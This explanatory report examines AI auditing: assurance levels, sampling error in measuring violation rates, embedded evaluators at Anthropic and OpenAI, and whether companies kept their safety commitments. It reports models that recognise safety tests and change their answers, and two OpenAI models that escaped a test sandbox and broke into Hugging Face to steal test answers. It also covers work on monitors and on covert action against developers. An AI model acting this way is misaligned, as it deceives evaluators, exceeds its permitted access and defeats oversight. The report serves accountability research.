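Two auditors can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. The level describes how confident the auditor is, not how well the company did, so an auditor could conclude with a high AAL that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
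|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, a few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a limited set of internal documents; written statements from the company | Most of what the company states | Standard tests and the documents revealed no glaring faults in that system | Yes; evaluators had run early examples by January 2026 |
| AAL-2, several months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs and training data; decision records; interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | In the areas examined, practice matches policy, and the company did not pick only its favourable results | Probably; the proposal expected this by mid-2026, given investment in methods and in protecting trade secrets |
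| AAL-3, several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The claim is very likely true, and the company has not hidden a major training run | Not yet; perhaps in early 2027 if investment had begun soon after the proposal |
| AAL-4, continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspection of hardware, and unannounced visits by several independent teams | That nobody has a completely new method of cheating or has broken well-studied encryption | The company is complying even if it has the money and motive to cheat | Not yet; perhaps in late 2027 on the same condition |

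The honesty clause shows what the levels mean in practice. At AAL-1, an auditor could question Example AI's assistant and read the company's rating guide, but would not see users' conversations. The auditor could report finding few false statements in a three-week test, but the clause limits the rate of false statements in real use, which such a test does not measure.

An AAL-2 auditor could sample the conversations, match them to the logs and confirm that the model under audit is the one customers get. AAL-2 is about the lowest level at which an auditor could say that the company had complied with the clause, and the auditor would still have to assume that the company had supplied a complete list of conversations. An AAL-3 auditor would watch the systems that produce the list and could investigate any doubts.

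AAL-4 would be excessive for a promise about saved files. Brundage and colleagues intend it for agreements such as one between the United States and China on AI safety, where each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

Cost is the main reason not to demand the highest level everywhere. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. They suggest that frontier developers in general start with AAL-1, and that the few most advanced companies aim to reach AAL-2 soon.

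### What a sample can show

Suppose the auditor of Example AI finds violations in 14 of 2,000 randomly sampled conversations. The estimated violation rate is 0.7%, which suggests that the company kept its promise of a rate below 1%.

Another sample of 2,000 would probably have given a different number, perhaps 10 or 19. A 95% confidence interval allows for this. It comes from a method that, over many repeated samples, would capture the true rate about 95% of the time. The simplest version starts with the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation:

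√(0.007 × 0.993 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.0019, or 0.19 percentage points.

The range 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.7% is about 0.3% to 1.1%. This shortcut works poorly for rare events because it treats errors above and below the estimate as equally likely. The Wilson interval, a better method, gives roughly 0.4% to 1.2%.

The sample doesn't show whether Example AI kept its promise, because the interval includes rates above 1%, although most of it is below 1%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, about one sample in ten would still contain 14 or fewer violations. The company fails the quarter because its clause allows at most 12 violations, but the auditor should report that compliance "was not shown" rather than that the rate was too high.

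| Violations found | Estimated rate | 95% interval | Is the true rate below 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 in 2,000 | 0.7% | About 0.4% to 1.2% | Not shown |
| 35 in 5,000 | 0.7% | About 0.5% to 0.97% | Yes, narrowly |
| 60 in 2,000 | 3% | About 2.3% to 3.8% | No |
| 0 in 3,000 | 0% | Zero to about 0.1% | Yes |

The estimated rate in the second row is the same, but the larger sample is enough to settle the question. An auditor who has found 14 in 2,000 can't keep reading until the result improves, though, because each new look at the results is another opportunity to pass by chance. The auditor should fix the sample size in advance or use a method designed for repeated looks.

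An auditor who finds no violations in 3,000 randomly drawn conversations still can't comfortably rule out a violation rate of about 0.1%. If that were the true rate, a sample of this size would contain no violations about 5% of the time (0.999^3,000). For other large samples with no violations, dividing three by the sample size gives roughly the highest rate the auditor can't comfortably rule out.

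#### Errors in the sample

These intervals account only for random sampling error. They are calculated as if every eligible conversation had the same chance of selection. If the company's list leaves out a tenth of the conversations because users deleted them, and the violation rate is 0.7% on the list but 3% among the deleted conversations, the overall rate is 0.93%. A bigger sample from the same list would narrow the interval around 0.7%, making the auditor more confident in an estimate that is too low.

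The interval also widens if the auditor, for convenience, selects 400 users and reads five conversations from each, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. Someone who works with a broken spreadsheet tool, for example, may get five false reports in a row. If that similarity is moderate (a correlation of 0.2), the 2,000 conversations carry about as much information as 1,100 independent ones, and the upper end of the interval rises from 1.2% to about 1.4%.

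#### Errors in the grading

Raters make mistakes too, and when violations are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can greatly inflate the estimate. If the raters wrongly mark 0.5% of innocent conversations as violations, they will produce about ten false alarms in 2,000 conversations, which could account for most of the 14. Missed violations make the estimate too low. If the raters catch only 80% of real violations and raise no false alarms, the corrected estimate rises from 0.7% to almost 0.9%, and the interval becomes roughly 0.5% to 1.5%.

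The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to count how often models cheated in its tests. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cases of cheating that people had identified by hand to measure how many it missed. Because the monitor could still miss some cases, AISI treated its counts as the lowest plausible figures.

Similarly, an auditor can have experts recheck all the flagged conversations and a random selection of the rest. The random selection has to be large. If the experts reread 500 of the 1,986 unflagged conversations and find no missed violations, the true share of misses could still be about 0.6%, by the same rule of three. That would add 12 violations to the sample, for a total of 26, or 1.3%. An auditor could therefore report "0.7%, with no errors found on review" for an assistant that is over its limit.

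### Models that suspect a test

The arithmetic also depends on a model behaving in tests as it does in ordinary use, which has become harder to assume. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a type of test that often gives the model an opportunity to misbehave.

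A model that detects signs of a test may give the answers the testers are likely to want. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 test conversations and finds no violations, but the model mentions a possible test in 960 of them. All 1,000 results would suggest a violation rate of at most about 0.3%. If the auditor can't rely on those 960, the remaining 40 are consistent with a rate of up to about 7%. Even those 40 may be unreliable, because a model may detect signs of a test without mentioning them.

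A model can remark that a situation looks artificial and still act as it would have anyway, so the finding doesn't mean that the model misbehaves when it thinks nobody is looking. It might also suspect a test during much of its ordinary work, in which case its behaviour in tests could be a fair guide to its behaviour in real use. An auditor would want to know how often, in real use, the model says it suspects a test, and whether it behaves differently when it does, but the 96% figure alone doesn't show either.

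OpenAI also says its newer models increasingly recognise safety tests and change their answers. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), the company combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, and with AI agents that search for misbehaviour. More realistic tests may also help, since inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal that a situation is artificial. But a convincing test of a dangerous action may have to put something valuable at risk, which limits how realistic tests can be.

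Records of real use are probably the best way to check an honesty clause, because they show what the assistant told customers outside an auditor's test. They are less useful for rare and severe behaviour, because an auditor can't wait for a model to help with a biological weapon before deciding whether it would. For such behaviour, the auditor depends more on documents about training, safeguards and staff decisions. AISI also looks at the reasoning that models write out as they work, but it warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

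Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes two limits of testing at the end of development besides test awareness. First, some of the most serious risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Second, risk depends as much on the company's controls and habits, including whether its monitors cover every use and how staff respond to a warning, as on the model. An evaluator with only API access can see little of this, and Apollo concludes that evaluators need the same access as an employee.

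### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. Anthropic announced such an arrangement on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. The company gave six people from METR company equipment and a place to work. Their access to internal tools is close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

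According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can, however, require METR to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but both have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

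Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR freely published its highest-level conclusions about risk, but under the redaction terms Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

METR had the right to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, which is better than a silent redaction. But they can't check METR's reasoning, and METR acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same material. Relying on an expert's judgement of confidential evidence is normal in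 an audit, but it works better when the criteria are settled than when experts are unsure how to interpret the data.

#### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization receives access for a particular task. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

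According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including problems that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run and has a preliminary agreement to assess the monitors later.

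Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models. It will publish some results, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make improvements. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. The work may make the models safer, but an outsider who wants to know whether OpenAI kept a promise will probably learn more from the other three.

Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. It has published the most detailed terms, and they differ in several ways from METR's terms at Anthropic:

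| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and researchers who can explain them | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents; OpenAI decides on further requests |
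| Redaction | Anthropic can remove sensitive information; METR can say so and explain whether it mattered | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information; Transluce can say if it affected the conclusions |
| Delay | No fixed period known | OpenAI can request one | OpenAI receives the report in advance and can request one |
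| Publication | No company veto | Two reports on methods, conclusions and limits | Editorial control, but no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The ban on publishing results about internal models could matter a great deal, because Apollo expects some of the most severe risks to arise when models are used internally. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving OpenAI's staff, it could tell the company, and its full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Transluce could not publish the result.

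Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is sensible because an engineer's casual remark may be wrong or out of date, but it also gives OpenAI control over evidence that may exist nowhere else, such as an employee's account of why a team skipped a test. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how that limited its conclusions.

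NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It expects broader and deeper access in a second assessment in early 2027, though the details are not final. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily and the assessors are credible, but he argues that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge.

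METR's position at Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2 on the scale of assurance levels, with some features of AAL-3. The Transluce pilot includes some of the documents that AAL-2 calls for, but its six-week length is closer to AAL-1. But more access does not guarantee a better audit. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

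Most of these assessments concern severe risks, and none is known to cover promises about engagement. Transluce's review comes closest to covering the promises about honesty, because it will examine how well OpenAI's tests capture deception and manipulation. The review could show whether the tests are good, but measuring how often ChatGPT misleads its users would require a sample of their conversations and an agreed definition of a violation.

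## Have AI companies kept their published commitments?

Outside evaluators have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI only since autumn 2026, so most of the evidence on this question comes from public documents, tests of released models and arguments about wording. People often say that a company "broke its promise" in situations that differ a good deal:

| Situation | How to recognise it | Example |
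|---|---|---|
| Breach | The text is clear, and the company did something else | xAI released a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% when its limit was 50% |
| Disputed reading | The company and its critics disagree about what the text required | OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards |
| Change of the rule | The company replaced the text, so the old requirement no longer applies | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause |
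| Silence | Nobody outside can tell what the company did | Many companies published nothing about how they protect model weights |

### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments of 2023. For each of 30 indicators, a company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The evidence ends in December 2024.

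The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The average is 17% in the paper's summary, with 11 companies scoring zero, but 23% in its detailed scores, with ten companies scoring zero. The discrepancy comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which gets zero in the summary and full marks in the detailed scores.

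A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. The companies had promised to protect them, not to describe how, and a detailed description could help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, was a promise to publish something. A missing report is much closer to a breach of that commitment, as long as it covered the model in question. Companies averaged 64% on public reporting, and even OpenAI got no points for reporting its model's limitations or suitable uses.

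Some of the high scores are also misleading, and OpenAI's 83% doesn't mean that it kept 83% of its promises. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either, and most of those got the points anyway. All 16 belonged to the same government consortium, which earned each of them a point for joining a forum that shares information. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a useful step even if the company's other actions worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

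Companies can also judge their own compliance too generously. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information with governments and other companies by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues didn't count public releases as information sharing. Salesforce claimed credit for paying people who report security flaws, but it didn't say whether the scheme covered its AI systems, and Wang and colleagues gave it no point.

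#### Early and late signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Apple signed in July 2024, only five months before the evidence period ended. The September group had 15 months, so lack of time probably doesn't explain its low scores. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

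The companies' scores divide more clearly by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that works on safety, than by signing date. The forum's six members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Inflection, the only July 2023 signatory outside the forum, scored 37%, about the same as the weakest of the September group. Some of the later signatories developed few models of their own, so a promise to protect model weights made little sense for them.

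### Do models follow their developers' specs?

Wang and colleagues read documents, whereas *SpecEval* tested models directly. Its researchers, at Stanford and Virginia Tech, checked whether models behaved as their developers' published texts said they should. The test had four steps:

1. The researchers divided three texts into separate statements: 46 from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic and 23 from Google.
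2. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote prompts to test each statement. The researchers kept 20 per statement, or 2,360 in all, and checked a small sample by hand.
3. They gave the prompts to 16 models from six developers.
4. Another model, acting as judge, read the statement and the reply and decided whether the reply complied.

One of OpenAI's statements, for example, tells the model to be "rationally optimistic". When a student who had failed an exam asked for encouragement, GPT-4.1 broke this rule by making unrealistic guarantees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more balanced encouragement and complied.

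In the main results, each developer's own model both wrote the replies and judged whether they followed that developer's rules. Anthropic's model complied in 82% of replies, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%.

A result is harder for a developer to dismiss when its own model is the judge, because the developer can't blame a rival's model with different values. When the judge rejects a reply, at least one of the reply, the judgement and the wording of the rule is at fault, but the score doesn't show which.

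OpenAI's rule on imminent harm required the model to give only generic safety advice and to include a disclaimer. Judges marked down several models for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR could save someone's life. These answers broke the rule as written but arguably served its purpose. A company that trained its model to score better on this rule might make it less useful in an emergency.

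The judge's mistakes can also change the score a lot. Suppose a model follows a rule in 90% of its replies, and the judge catches every violation but wrongly rejects one good reply in ten. The measured score would be 81%, close to Anthropic's result. A high score isn't conclusive either, because a model that misunderstands a rule may break it and then approve its own reply. Averaging the scores of judges from all three developers changed the results little, which suggests that the models weren't simply grading themselves leniently, though all three judges could have made the same mistakes.

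The researchers chose prompts that would produce both good and bad replies, so these percentages don't measure how often models break the rules in everyday use. Comparisons between developers are also rough, because each model faced a different set of rules and a developer with easier rules could score higher. The researchers had GPT-4.1 answer trial prompts while they were developing the test, so the final selection may partly reflect which prompts were difficult for that model.

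The scores also don't measure broken promises. OpenAI calls its spec a target that its models don't yet fully meet. Google's text was a set of rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022, and Google had not promised that its Gemini models would follow them. Anthropic's text was the 2023 constitution, which had apparently stopped being the main document behind Claude's character. The models in the study, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also old. The study is more useful as a method that an auditor could repeat with current models and texts, if people check a sample of the judges' decisions.

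### The Seoul commitments

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by the February 2025 summit. xAI published a draft that month, but Gallagher, who writes for a group critical of the companies, says it was mostly placeholders. xAI published a more complete version in August, which was six months late if a framework has to contain actual thresholds and procedures, as the Seoul text requires.

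It is easier to check whether a company has published a framework than whether it follows one. Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that 12 companies had published or updated a framework in 2025 but that outside assessments of compliance were still limited. Sixteen companies had signed at Seoul and four more joined later. The difference between 20 and 12 doesn't show that eight companies broke their commitments, since a company could have published a framework earlier and left it unchanged.

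Most scorecards assess what the frameworks contain. METR's comparison does this, as does the Future of Life Institute's criticism of missing thresholds and audits. These assessments don't measure whether a company follows its framework, so a company could score well with a strict one that it ignores.

Compliance is hard to judge from outside. In February 2026, for example, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on difficult problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with visual puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", and more than doubling a score seems to qualify.

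Gallagher reports that a Google spokesperson first said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggested that Deep Think had been using the newer model all along. If Google ran the right tests before the update, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the model, even though users couldn't see the results. Outsiders can't check this because they don't have the dates and results of those tests.

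### Did OpenAI skip a required safeguard?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity under its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three of the company's hacking tests.

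OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires, among other things, that a model rated High for cybersecurity have safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". This roughly means protection against a model that works against the company while many of its staff are using it. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a formal report on internal safeguards.

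In the same document, OpenAI said it had recently realised that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

#### What the framework says

The framework's text gives OpenAI some support. Its explanation of the risk, next to the list of requirements, describes a model that could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Another table requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category. That rule would add little for models rated High for cybersecurity if they all needed these safeguards already.

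But the requirement itself has no condition about autonomy. It does have one about large-scale internal deployment, so OpenAI could have added one for autonomy if it had wanted to. The framework also lists a lack of autonomy among the arguments the company can use to show that its safeguards are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should have made that argument in a safeguards report instead of treating it as a reason it didn't need one.

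An outside reader had reached nearly the same interpretation as the critics long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 LessWrong post, concluded that a High cybersecurity rating would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the wording was unambiguous.

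#### Whether the model lacked autonomy

The second disagreement is about the model's capacity for long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes, such as a public test of command-line tasks. In Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that its experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the results. The Midas Project, the watchdog in the headline, replied that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped international rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

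The system card also includes a finding by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong, because a model that can work on a problem for that long may still be unable to run a whole attack without direction. But OpenAI applied different standards of proof to hacking ability and autonomy. It assumed that the model might have High hacking ability because it couldn't rule this out, and assumed that the model lacked autonomy because its substitute tests hadn't shown any.

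The critics' reading fits the text better, but OpenAI's has some basis, so this case is disputed and less clearly a breach than xAI's. Either way, OpenAI should have published the clarification before the release. Nobody outside the company was responsible for settling the question beforehand. The Midas Project also claims that the release broke California law, which OpenAI denies.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins et al., 2025) compares what the framework permits with what it claims, and concludes that reducing AI risks takes stronger governance than industry self-regulation. Under the framework, for example, the Safety Advisory Group only recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice.

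### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They reached the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model.

The incident made the February defence much harder to repeat. According to Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*, the models reportedly worked independently for days, and OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity. If the model also had long-range autonomy, both sides' readings of the framework required a report on misalignment safeguards. An auditor could ask OpenAI whether and when it wrote one.

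Critics also asked whether the models had reached Critical, the framework's highest level. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought the models met this definition on a plain reading, but conceded that the flaws they exploited might not have been severe enough.

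His doubt applies only to the first route, because the second doesn't depend on how severe the flaws were. Even under the second, two competent assessors could disagree about whether the attack was new or whether Hugging Face was well protected. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the standard, but it promised a review with outside advisers and a public technical report.

#### Did OpenAI halt development?

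If a model is rated Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached this level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating and called Astra the first model to receive it, so OpenAI had apparently not given GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating.

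OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says that in between, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also tightened security and expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the workloads it covered. At publication, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold and many Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems, but some training and testing continued under the new controls.

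OpenAI has not made clear the details that determine whether this satisfied the rule. The halt ends once the company has *specified* adequate safeguards, so OpenAI could have complied by writing the standards before it resumed work. A separate rule requires the safeguards themselves to reduce the risk enough during development. An auditor would need to know when OpenAI finished the Critical standard and which Astra training ran before that date. It's also debatable whether the halt should have started on 7 August, when Astra "may" have been Critical, or only when OpenAI confirmed that it was.

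In the 2025 framework, OpenAI also said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. In August, when Astra was possibly at that level, OpenAI was still planning the update. On 28 September, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. This was not a breach, because OpenAI had only said it expected to make the update, not promised to. But outsiders had to piece together the current rules from an old framework and a series of blog posts.

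### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in such cases.

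Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider it made the change because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". By this reasoning, a careful company that stops alone may leave the most advanced models to less careful ones. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from an all-or-nothing trigger to more flexible responses. The new version has sections on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and Risk Reports.

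Gallagher quotes a further reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky said the old rule created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a ruinous slowdown. He didn't believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. His argument points to a real weakness in strict rules that a company applies to itself, because a stricter penalty gives the company a stronger motive to misjudge the evidence. But Anthropic could have addressed this by letting an outsider decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. That would have kept the promise to pause, but it wouldn't have protected Anthropic from losing ground to competitors.

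Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic probably didn't break the old policy as written, because the policy allowed amendments and no one is known to have shown that it missed a required pause before removing the rule. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic removed the promise partly for that reason. In 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

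While it lasted, the old policy led Anthropic to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Those safeguards were expensive, but much less so than stopping work on the next model would have been, so applying them shows little about whether Anthropic would have paused.

Anthropic had also written a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy California's law. Gallagher says it is much thinner than the scaling policy and defines levels of risk without binding Anthropic to particular safeguards. Anthropic could therefore drop the pause without weakening the document it used to comply with the law. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for the same purpose in May and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. An accusation that either company broke its framework is therefore ambiguous unless the document is specified.

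The change may also conflict with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic still lists among its promises. Anthropic promised there not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed its own thresholds, with no exception for when competitors continue developing such models. It would have to explain how it can keep this promise under a policy that no longer commits it to pausing alone.

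## Does outside auditing improve conduct, and who checks the auditors?

The companies that signed the Joint Commitment are due to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, but AI audits are too new to show whether this will change what the companies do. Other industries have used outside auditors and certifiers for much longer, and researchers have measured the results for factories, chemical companies and websites. Auditing reduced pollution in one Indian state but made no detectable difference in the American chemical industry.

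### Polluting factories in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. Under the scheme's rules, audit teams needed scientific degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. They could not audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

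Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that many of the audit reports were false. They sent independent engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors had reported 7% of particle readings from factory chimneys as above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Factories also reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

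The trial covered 473 factories for two years. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate high enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements (back-checks).
4. In the second year, auditors whose figures were closest to the back-checks earned more.

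Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The factories' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). The reduction was mainly in water pollution and among the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Part of the average effect comes from a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

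The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they did not randomise its timing. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, for example, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks.

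The regulator's powers probably mattered too, since more honest reports might have changed little if it had ignored them. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off utilities at about a tenth of the factories. It reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, which would explain why the dirtiest factories improved most.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

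The American chemical industry tried self-regulation without penalties. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Five years later, the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on emissions. For instance, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could choose by how much, and might comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had not expelled any of them for failing to comply.

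In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) studied 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the emissions expected for its size and type of production. Members of Responsible Care improved no faster than other companies, and more slowly in some of the statistical models. Companies that polluted more than expected were also more likely to be members.

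The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in this period, so a member could have truthfully advertised a large reduction since joining even if the programme had contributed nothing. AI companies' safety results may be misleading in the same way, because a model can improve for reasons unrelated to the company's commitments.

King and Lenox warn that their models explain little of the variation between facilities, and that members may have looked dirtier because they reported emissions more carefully. They still conclude that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties. They contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the nuclear industry's safety body. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

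#### What outside certification added

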